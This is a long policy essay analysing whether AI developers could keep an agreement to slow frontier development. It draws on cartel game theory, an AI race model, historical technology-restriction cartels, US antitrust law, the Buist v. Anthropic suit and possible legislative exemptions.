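If K is 100, which is the company's own value under the agreement, p has to be at least 13.6%. The people who run the company may also count the harm to themselves, their families and everyone else. If that raises K to 500, a p of 2.7% is enough.

Fear of disaster can deter a company that punishment cannot, because a disaster would hurt even a cheater that won. With a 20% chance of a decisive lead, a breach is worth 158.2, and the company would cheat even if punishment took away all its later profits when it failed to win that lead. If a disaster would cause the company a loss (K) of 500, a probability (p) of about 12% that its breach causes one would be enough to make it comply.

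Only the risk that the breach adds counts toward p. If each racing developer has a separate 10% chance of causing a disaster, the first one to race adds ten percentage points of risk. A fourth developer that joins three others adds only about seven, because one of the three may cause a disaster anyway. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals may even believe that winning would lower the risk. Amodei's case for building AI at all rests partly on similar reasoning, since he argues that staying out could leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

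Developers can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same agreement. The table shows four companies that differ only in their estimates of p.

| Estimate of p | Expected loss if K is 100 | Choice | Expected loss if K is 500 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | Breach | 5 | Breach |
| 3% | 3 | Breach | 15 | Comply |
| 10% | 10 | Breach | 50 | Comply |
| 20% | 20 | Comply | 100 | Comply |

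The members of a price cartel may argue about shares, but they all know that a higher price is good for them. In an agreement to slow down, the least worried company may see no benefit at all, and its breach could be enough to restart the race. That company's estimate of p is also likely to be too low. Suppose p is really 5%, K is 500, and each developer independently has a one-in-five chance of mistakenly putting p below 2.7%. The chance that at least one does so is 59% with four developers (1 − 0.8⁴) and 83% with eight.

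Market prices and sales reports cannot settle the disagreement. Amodei wrote in November that he rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems. This is reasonable, but it lets each developer assume that its own precautions make its p small. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

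Meta may already see no benefit in an agreement. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, compared the proposed slowdown to the oil exporters' cartel and wrote that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "certainly wants no part of one". Zuckerberg may think the danger is small, or expect Meta to gain from racing whatever the danger. A fine could deter Meta in either case, because its effect does not depend on what Meta believes about p.

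### A model of the race

Developers can also choose how much risk to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which could move faster by taking fewer precautions. They made these assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to μ (mu), with every value equally likely.
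- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

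A high μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in races the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost. This gives

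s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ is at least en. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if teams know everyone's |
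|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 8 | 75% | 78% | 78% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in this model, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI less safe. The one exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

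Extra competitors normally help a cartel's customers by pushing the price down, but in most versions of the race model they increase everyone's risk. Lower enmity between teams reduces that risk. For four teams, halving enmity (e) to 0.5 lowers the three figures in the table to 0%, 36% and 39%. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

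Information about capabilities also raises the risk, compared with a race in which no team knows its own capabilities or its rivals'. If the leading team sees a rival close behind, it cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The teams in the model have no agreement to check, so this result doesn't contradict cartel theory, in which members need to see what the others are doing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

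AI companies could partly avoid the conflict by sharing information about compliance but not capability. A company that learned it was only two weeks behind a rival might find it harder to keep waiting. An auditor could confirm that each company had stayed below its compute cap without telling the others how good its newest model was.

The percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. In that model, the teams compete in a single race with one winner, agree on how dangerous each choice is, and ignore harm to outsiders. If they counted that harm, they would choose more safety than the formulas give.

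### Whether a slowdown also raises profits

A slowdown could also raise its members' profits, because they would spend less on research. Suppose four developers compete for a market worth 160 before research costs, and each one's share of the market equals its share of total research spending. By the same calculation as for the miners' delivery spending, each spends 30 and receives 40, for a profit of 10. If all four halve their spending, their market shares stay the same and each one's profit rises to 25.

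Some of the saving would come from work that the companies now duplicate. Four teams may pay separately to discover the same training method. But duplication also makes a discovery more likely. If each of four teams has an independent 30% chance of finding a method, there is a 76% chance that at least one will.

Slower research could also shrink the market, because customers who expect much better models every few months may spend less if progress slows. In the example, the agreement raises profits only if the market stays above 100, a fall of less than 37.5%.

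AI companies' current capital costs make it less likely that a slowdown would save them money quickly. Anthropic's existing commitments will cost it roughly $110 billion a year until the end of 2030, and a slowdown would not cancel them. If Anthropic divided its computing as in Dean and Larsen's illustration, cutting research from 64% to 20% of the total would free capacity worth about $48 billion a year. Anthropic would still have to pay for that capacity, so it would gain only if it could sell the extra service to customers or sign fewer contracts later.

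### Doctorow's charge and the companies' answer

The writer and technology critic Cory Doctorow thinks the real purpose of an AI moratorium is relief from competition. His *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) argues that customers can switch chatbots so easily that no company can stop spending and collect profits from a finished model, because a rival would immediately release a better one. He calls this a "Red Queen's Race", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place.

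Doctorow argues that the companies could escape only by agreeing not to compete. Antitrust law forbids that, and customers could turn to Chinese open-weight models, which he says are about four months behind. Warnings about superintelligence would solve both problems if they persuaded the government to permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models. Doctorow also points out that large technology companies have restrained competition before, for example by secretly agreeing not to recruit one another's engineers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

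Doctorow overstates how easily customers leave. He first wrote that all of OpenAI's best customers had moved to Claude almost overnight after a major update. In a column two days later, *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, he changed this to "scores" of them. OpenAI still had annualized revenue of about $50 billion in November.

Low switching costs would also make his proposed pact harder to keep. If customers immediately moved to the best model, a company that secretly built a better one could take most of the market. The companies might therefore be unable to trust one another even if they badly wanted relief from competition.

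Amodei had addressed this kind of accusation in September, four days before Doctorow's first article. He wrote that Anthropic had long supported regulation, even when critics accused it of "hype" and regulatory capture, and that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". He also agreed with the critics that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Altman's offer to start on safety without an antitrust exemption is another partial answer, since Doctorow's theory depends on the companies wanting an exemption.

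The timing of Amodei's essay fits either explanation. Karpf noted that Anthropic was about to go public after two profitable quarters and was describing a possible market worth $30 trillion. A company in that position might want to protect its lead, but it also has a reason not to tell investors that it plans to grow more slowly.

The companies may be motivated by both safety and profit. A profit motive would even help an agreement survive, because it raises C, the profit from complying. A slowdown that cost every member money would rely on fear of disaster or on government penalties. The profit motive is harmful if it leads the companies to choose limits that protect their income without restricting the dangerous research.

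### Telling the motives apart

Outsiders cannot observe motives, but they can check whether the companies accept terms that would be inconvenient for a cartel.

| Test | Why it would count in the companies' favor | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They let outside evaluators report dangers to the public or a regulator | Bad findings could delay a profitable product | Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has said it will accept them |
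| They continue to compete on price | Customers receive some of the savings | The three steps in Amodei's September plan include no limit on prices |
| They loosen the limit when safeguards are good enough | A cartel would want to keep it | Pachocki's plan has this feature, while Anthropic's 14-day wait is a fixed period |
| They leave developers of weaker models alone | The rules do not block newcomers | Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait covers only significantly more capable models |
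| They accept costs before their rivals do | A profit cartel gives members little reason to go first | Anthropic delayed its next large training run alone |

The first test needs care, because the lysine cartel also used auditors, who checked that members kept their promises to one another. Evaluators are better evidence of a safety motive if they can report that an agreed limit is too loose and the company cannot stop them from publishing that finding.

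Prices are also an unreliable sign of whether companies are competing. If companies moved chips from research to serving customers, prices might fall even though the companies had stopped competing hard, and prices might rise without any collusion if demand grew faster than the supply of chips. Several companies with spare capacity raising their prices together would be more suspicious. Anthropic's delay is also weak evidence by itself, since waiting six weeks may do it little harm.

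### The American carmakers, 1969

Rivals have made agreements about technology before, sometimes citing public benefits as a reason. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The government had encouraged carmakers to work together on equipment for reducing air pollution, but TIME reported that the department accused them of having used that cooperation since 1953 to delay the equipment.

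One of the devices fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. The department said the companies could have installed it a year before the 1963 models but agreed to wait. It also said they falsely claimed that new exhaust controls were technologically impossible for all 1966 models. According to the department, they agreed to install them only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. If so, outsiders ended the delay, as they have ended many price cartels.

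The alleged agreement would have spared each carmaker from paying for equipment before its rivals had to. Car buyers would have saved a few dollars, but the delay would have harmed everyone who breathed the exhaust. The carmakers denied any wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government wanted.

The case never went to trial. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without bringing an indictment, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970), and the two sides settled after eight months of negotiation. States and cities tried to block the settlement because they wanted a judgment or an admission of liability to support their own damages claims. The court gave them neither, but it arranged for claimants to seek access to the grand jury's evidence.

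The settlement banned further agreements of this kind. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California later replaced it with a modified version. The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) barred the companies from agreeing to delay pollution-control devices but allowed lawful joint research. It also required them to license certain older patents for free on request, and was to expire after five years.

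### The German diesel cartel, 2021

The German carmakers Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen also restricted a technology that would have protected the public. Their diesel cars sprayed a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which are harmful pollutants. A larger tank allowed cleaner exhaust between refills but took up trunk space. From June 2009 to October 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills. The European Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing to do so.

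Daimler revealed the agreement to the Commission and escaped a fine of about €727 million. BMW and Volkswagen paid €875 million between them, in the first European cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development.

Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* that the average tank, at 16 liters, was about 13 liters too small for cars to meet the emissions limit on the road. The Commission did not decide whether the cars met the limit. The smaller tanks lowered carmakers' costs and left buyers with trunk space worth about €231 to them. By the paper's estimate, the pollution outweighed these gains and left society €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion worse off. Alé-Chilet and colleagues considered the fine large enough to make up for the harm, but they took the fine to be €2.7 billion. The Commission's figure is €875 million,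 which is below their lowest estimate of the harm.

The risk of penalties also explains why the companies acted together. A carmaker that alone installed a very small tank would have stood out to regulators, and a rival that obeyed the rules could have reported it. When all three had small tanks, none had a reason to report the others, and a government might hesitate to punish a whole industry. Acting together reduced the group's expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million.

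AI developers could misuse common safety standards in the same way. If they all agreed to run the same weak tests, none would look careless by comparison, and each would save time and money. In a letter to the carmakers, *Case AT.40178* (2021), the European Commission's competition department saw no reason to pursue the minimum quality requirements that the companies had drawn up together for some parts, because each company remained free to set stricter ones. An AI safety standard could guard against misuse in the same way, as a minimum that any developer may exceed.

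### The Dutch coal plants, 2013

The agreement most like an AI slowdown was one in which Dutch electricity companies promised to do less of something harmful. As part of a national energy agreement between the government, employers, unions and environmental groups, they planned to close five 1980s coal plants early. The plants made up about 10% of the country's generating capacity.

The companies' trade association asked the Dutch competition authority, ACM, whether the plan was lawful. ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* compares the costs and benefits for electricity users from 2016 to 2021. Closing the plants would raise the wholesale price by about 0.9%, which would cost users €75 million a year. It would also prevent annual emissions of 1.5 million kilograms of nitrogen oxides (valued at €9.40 a kilogram), 2 million of sulfur dioxide (€5.40) and 100,000 of fine particles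 (€44.30). ACM valued these reductions at about €30 million a year in total, so users would lose €45 million a year overall.

ACM gave almost no value to the 4.7 million tons of carbon dioxide that the plants would no longer emit each year, because other companies could buy the unused emission rights under the European trading system and emit the same amount. Any saving from cheaper emission rights would also be spread across Europe, so little of it would reach Dutch users.

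These two points matter even more for AI, because outsiders may do the research that members give up, and most of the safety benefit goes to people who are not the companies' customers. The result can also depend heavily on how the assessor values such benefits. If the reduction in carbon dioxide had been real and ACM had valued it at about €10 a ton, the benefits of the coal plan would have matched its cost. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI slowdown, because the main benefit is a lower chance of a disaster, and developers disagree about how likely a disaster is.

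The assessment was not a formal ruling, but ACM said that the plan as it stood broke Dutch competition rules. Don's *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* reports that critics thought ACM should have judged the whole energy agreement and had undervalued the benefits. The companies had argued that they would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead, but ACM did not accept that investment as a direct benefit of closing the plants.

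*‘Closing coal-fired power stations breaks competition law’* (DutchNews.nl, 2013) reported that the body that had brokered the agreement said it would look for a lawful way to close the plants. One member, Delta, which owned one of the plants, may already have been wavering. In a letter to parliament, the Minister van Economische Zaken (2013) responded to questions about a report that the company was threatening to ignore the energy agreement. *Green Agreement in the Electricity Market* (Noviello and Tey, 2021) later compared electricity prices before and after the closures in 2016 and 2017.

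## How competition law treats an agreement to slow down

American law could be stricter with AI developers than Dutch law was with the electricity companies. The Dutch authority weighed the benefits of closing the coal plants against the costs, but an American court may rule an agreement to produce less illegal without considering its benefits. Legal risk also makes an agreement harder to keep, because members may have to pay damages for complying with it and cannot ask a court to enforce it.

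### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban most business contracts, because most of them restrict trade in some way. For example, a mining company that promises its ore to one buyer can no longer sell it to another. The courts therefore forbid only unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of identifying them.

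Judges examine most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market. The defendants can then point to a benefit, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. These cases can take years, and plaintiffs usually lose.

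Under the simpler per se rule, courts condemn certain types of agreement without examining their effects or the reasons for them, so a plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement exists. Price fixing is the best-known example. Limits on output normally fall under the same rule because they have the same result. If the two mining companies agree to sell 30 tons each, customers pay $60 a ton, just as they would if the companies had agreed on that price.

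Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that the probability of harm from such agreements "is so high". But the Court did not apply the per se rule in that case, which concerned a limit on how many football games each college could show on television. It used the rule of reason because colleges have to cooperate on some rules to have a football season at all, and it still struck the limit down. AI developers would find this exception hard to use, since each can build and sell a model without any agreement with its rivals.

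Cooperation that doesn't limit anyone's output is much safer legally. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, describes how Anthropic withheld a model that had found thousands of security flaws and how it formed Project Glasswing, a group of more than 40 companies that maintain critical internet infrastructure. The group includes Apple, Google and Microsoft. Rivals can repair software flaws together without promising to develop their own products more slowly.

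Private plaintiffs harmed by an illegal agreement can collect three times their losses, and each defendant is liable for the whole amount. The Sherman Act also allows prison sentences of up to ten years, although prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for cartels that fix prices, rig bids or divide markets.

### The engineers' safety defense

The Supreme Court considered a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete for a project on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before negotiating the fee. The society argued that competitive bidding would encourage cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

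The Court rejected this defense without deciding whether low bids really made buildings less safe. It called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead). Congress had already decided that competition benefits the country, and only Congress could make an exception, so the engineers could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was bad for their industry.

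The case for an AI slowdown is close to the engineers' argument. Amodei argues that competition pushes developers to move too fast, and his plan is meant to reduce that pressure. The precedent would therefore be a problem even under the rule of reason, because courts applying that rule consider benefits to competition, and a lower risk of disaster is a different kind of benefit.

Developers could argue that safety benefits competition. Customers may buy more AI if they trust it, and common safety standards can help a market grow. This argument works better for shared tests than for a pause, because a pause doesn't make existing products safer.

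Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic, widely spread, and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that starts only after a failed test.

The distinction is not entirely clear, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. A stronger difference is that courts can make a careless engineer pay damages, and that prospect encourages care, whereas no court could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed most of humanity. But a judge might reply that such a large danger is even more reason for Congress, rather than a few companies, to make the decision.

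Lower courts have occasionally considered social benefits. In 1993, a federal appeals court reviewed an agreement among the Ivy League universities and MIT to offer the same financial aid to students admitted by more than one of them. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether the agreement had helped poorer students attend. AI developers could cite that decision, but nonprofit universities giving money to students are much more sympathetic defendants than companies competing for billions of dollars in revenue.

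### Why a pause that works is easy to prove

Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating could make a pause effective and would also help establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The table applies his point to each feature.

| Feature | How it helps the pause hold | What it could show in court |
|---|---|---|
| A firm commitment | Each company knows what the others will do | The terms of the agreement and who joined it |
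| Notice of failed tests | A company can report a danger without giving its rivals a lead | That one company's result caused the others to stop |
| Verification | The others discover a breach sooner | That rivals checked one another's compliance |
| Penalties | Cheating becomes less profitable | That each company gave up its freedom to proceed |

A price cartel can hide its scorecards and quotas from prosecutors, but a safety agreement needs public trust and outside inspectors. Its members would therefore have to produce much of the evidence against themselves.

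The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to one another, as Felstead shows by comparing versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause after a failed test, he sees little antitrust concern, even if public pressure influences the decision. A formal contract to pause carries the greatest risk, because a court could treat it as a "naked horizontal output restriction", meaning an agreement among competitors to limit output when no larger joint project requires the limit.

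Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. Felstead finds this version easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Signing separately does not always protect companies. In 2010, five publishers each signed their own e-book contract with Apple, and a federal appeals court later found that Apple had organized an agreement among them to raise prices.

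The developers could reduce the risk by letting the auditor set the criteria independently, allowing each company to leave at any time, and removing the rule that one company's failure stops the others. Each change would make the contracts look less like a cartel but would also weaken the pause.

If a formal contract turned out to be illegal, the members also couldn't collect the fines or bank deposits meant to deter cheating.

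### Holding back without an agreement

Section 1 applies only when companies act together. A developer may slow down alone, even partly because it expects its rivals to follow. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is lawful by itself even when every company in the industry behaves the same way.

The leading modern case is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories, and their customers claimed the companies had agreed to do so. The complaint quoted one chief executive as saying that entering a rival's territory might earn a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court found the complaint insufficient because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out. Plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior that is merely consistent with one is not enough.

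An older case is less favorable to AI companies. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent the same letter to eight film distributors, demanding minimum ticket prices for their films. The letter named all eight, so each distributor knew the others had received the same demand. They largely complied, and the Court found an agreement without proof that the distributors had spoken to one another. The Court considered it enough that each distributor knew the plan depended on joint action and took part.

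Like that letter, Amodei's September essay openly proposed joint limits to the companies that would have to adopt them. But the distributors changed their contracts, whereas Altman, Musk and Hassabis only expressed support. The resemblance would be much closer if their companies adopted the same limit within a few days of one another.

A company can also face legal action for publicly inviting rivals to coordinate, even if none accept. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, accused the advertising company Valassis of using an earnings call to invite its only rival to end a price war. Valassis settled the case, which the FTC had brought under a separate law against unfair competition that private plaintiffs cannot use.

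Competition law gives developers the most room to slow down when each would do so without a promise from the others. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a good example. OpenAI could probably copy it if it had its own safety reasons and did not discuss the decision with Anthropic. Saying "we will wait if you will" is riskier because it sounds like an offer.

This limits how much tacit restraint can achieve. A firm may make its own restraint conditional on its rivals' restraint, but telling them so brings it closer to an agreement. The firms therefore have to do without the kind of conversation that helped the students in Exeter.

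A developer can still commit itself without involving its rivals. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. Anthropic could write its 14-day wait into its framework, and OpenAI could separately do the same. Each would then risk a state penalty for not waiting, with no contract between them. But the fine is small for companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

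### Buist v. Anthropic

The lawsuit over the September pledges, *Buist v. Anthropic*, could test where American courts draw this line. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California.

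Each of the four plaintiffs pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent all paying subscribers to these services in the United States, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They are asking for triple damages, a jury trial and an injunction (a court order against the conduct).

The plaintiffs treat the speed of improvement as a kind of output. A subscriber pays for a service that the companies keep improving, so an agreement to improve it more slowly gives the subscriber less for the same money. The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down on its own.

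According to Stan, the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own statements, and contains no leaked emails, secret witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. They also use the July letter as evidence that coordination began earlier.

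They do not allege that the safety concerns are false. They would not need to under the per se rule, because a sincere motive is no defense.

#### The exchange about a waiver

Amodei's essay created a particular problem for the defendants. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, the companies' discussions, and that this would require "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs reply that no such waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency has ordered the companies to coordinate.

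Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Stan, the plaintiffs present Amodei's question about legality as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

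Lehane's confirmation is probably the more useful evidence because it shows that three of the companies were talking in private, but it does not show what they discussed. Several weeks of talks about test methods or security incidents would be quite different from several weeks about how fast to train new models. Amodei's request for a waiver is also ambiguous, since it could come from a company that has already made an agreement or from one that wants to know whether it may begin negotiating.

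#### The difficulty of showing harm

The alleged agreement was less than a week old when the plaintiffs sued, and none of the September statements delayed a particular model. To calculate damages, the plaintiffs would have to show what each company would have released without the agreement, when, and how much more it would have been worth to subscribers.

Suppose the agreement delayed a better model by three days, and 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month received nothing of value during that time. Each would lose $2, so triple damages would come to $60 million. If the agreement instead delayed a model worth an extra $5 a month by six months, each subscriber would lose $30, and triple damages would come to $900 million. Nobody outside the companies can tell which scenario is closer to the truth, or whether the agreement delayed anything. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra within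 three months of Astra's release.

An injunction is easier to obtain in this respect, because the plaintiffs need to show only that an illegal agreement threatens to harm them. It could also do more to undermine a slowdown. In the running example, a 20% chance in each period that a court ends the agreement raises the critical discount factor from 0.56 to 0.69, because the members expect to benefit from complying for fewer periods.

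#### The companies' answer

The four companies did not immediately respond when Huamani asked for comment the day after the filing. Defendants in such cases usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint, and the parties would then argue about *Twombly*. The companies could say that the replies to Amodei's essay were too vague to form an agreement, especially Musk's, which was three words long.

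They could also argue that much of their conduct was lobbying. Companies may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition, and the July letter was a request to the government. The plaintiffs accept this principle and say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

If the judge allows the case to continue, the plaintiffs could demand emails, meeting notes and training schedules, which would show whether the private talks concerned safety methods or speed. The documents might also include Anthropic's reasons for its six-week training delay. Anthropic could present the delay as its own decision, while the plaintiffs could call it the first result of the September agreement.

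### What each way out would do for stability

Legal risk makes cheating on an agreement more attractive. In the running example, suppose an agreement exposes each member to expected damages of 3 per period for as long as it lasts. The profit from complying falls from 10 to 7. A cheater is still a member in the period of its breach, so its profit also falls by 3, from 15 to 12. But once the agreement collapses, the companies return to racing and incur no further damages.

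| Legal position | Profit from complying | Profit in the period of a breach | Profit from racing | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal risk | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0.56 |
| Expected damages of 3 per period | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Expected damages of 1 per period | 9 | 14 | 6 | 0.63 |
| No legal risk, and an expected fine of 3 for a breach | 10 | 12 | 6 | 0.33 |

If expected damages reached 4 per period, complying would be worth no more than racing, and no company would have a financial reason to take part.

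#### Agency guidance

The mildest remedy would be for the government to explain what developers may do. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that labs want to work together but fear antitrust liability, and that policymakers already have the tools to help. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026, they opened a joint inquiry into new ones, and several commenters asked for protection for AI safety work. Felstead wants the agencies to state in the new guidelines when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

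A group of companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. Requesting a letter might help AI developers agree on terms, since they would have to write them down in detail.

But neither guidelines nor a letter would bind a court, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff. The four subscribers could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved all of Amodei's plan. The department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, also sounded cautious in April, when he said he wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

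#### Registration under a research law

Congress could go further by extending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began in 1984 as a law protecting joint research and later grew to cover production. Under the act, courts judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their venture face only actual damages, not triple damages.

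In the example, this would reduce expected damages from 3 to 1 per period and lower the critical discount factor from 0.83 to 0.63. The real reduction could be larger, because the companies would also be more likely to win under the rule of reason. Public registration would also give them an official record of who had joined.

The current act suits the kinds of cooperation that Felstead (2025) lists in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, such as joint safety testing and pooling resources, but it does not suit a pause. It generally does not protect agreements that restrict what members may research outside the venture, unless the restriction is needed to stop one member from misusing another's secrets. A pause is such a restriction, so Congress would have to add a new category for it, with its own limits on what the companies could discuss.

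#### A narrow waiver

Amodei's waiver would cover certain safety conversations. Developers could then settle borderline cases, such as which models count as similar, and would probably find it easier to cooperate. But the waiver might not allow them to carry out a limit they arrived at in those conversations.

The government cannot fully grant such a waiver by declining to prosecute, because private plaintiffs could still sue. Informal encouragement from officials would not protect companies either. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline to raise prices, the Supreme Court said that officials' approval would not have protected the companies unless Congress had authorized officials to give it. The White House's voluntary safety accord would therefore not, by itself, exempt its signatories.

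Congress has authorized supervised agreements before. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. It requires government oversight and records of meetings. The government used the law during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. A president would have to stretch the law's purpose to cover a slowdown, because officials have mainly used it to help companies produce more.

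Congress could also write a new exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations. A broad exemption would remove the damages from the example and return the critical discount factor to 0.56. The exemption itself would not punish cheaters, but it could let members enforce their contract in court.

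The universities' experience shows why the conditions of an exemption matter. After the 1993 decision, Congress allowed universities to use a common method to calculate financial aid if they admitted students without considering whether they could pay. Students sued in 2022, claiming that some of the universities had favored wealthy applicants and so had lost their protection. Several universities paid large settlements. An AI company could face similar claims if it discussed prices at a safety meeting.

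The universities' exemption also had an expiry date. Such dates let Congress check whether an exemption is causing harm, but a known date would give AI developers a last round. Congress could reduce this problem by renewing the exemption well before it ended.

#### A law that orders the restraint

Felstead prefers a statute with mandatory stops at set capability thresholds. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its rivals. A state law can sometimes remove the problem too. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California program that limited how many raisins growers could sell, because the state itself had ordered and supervised the limit. Congress could still override a state law that slowed AI development.

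This option would improve stability the most. If cheating carried an expected fine of 3, the critical discount factor would fall to 0.33, and a fine of 5 would remove the gain from cheating. Unlike an exemption, a statute could also bind Meta.

A statute would require legislators to define the thresholds in advance, and a rule written for today's models could soon be too loose or too strict. Companies would also have a strong incentive to influence the thresholds.

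### Objections to an exemption

Hanley and Rao dismiss the request for an exemption as a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. If the companies can discuss the most urgent dangers under existing law, they have much less need for an exemption. Altman's statement that OpenAI does not need to wait for one supports this point, although the *Buist* plaintiffs used it against him.

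FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted in September that companies could sincerely ask for more safety regulation while asking for permission to agree on limits themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be consistent, because a law may take years to pass and an antitrust exemption could cover the time until then. But companies that had an exemption might lose interest in the law, especially if it would be stricter than their own agreement.

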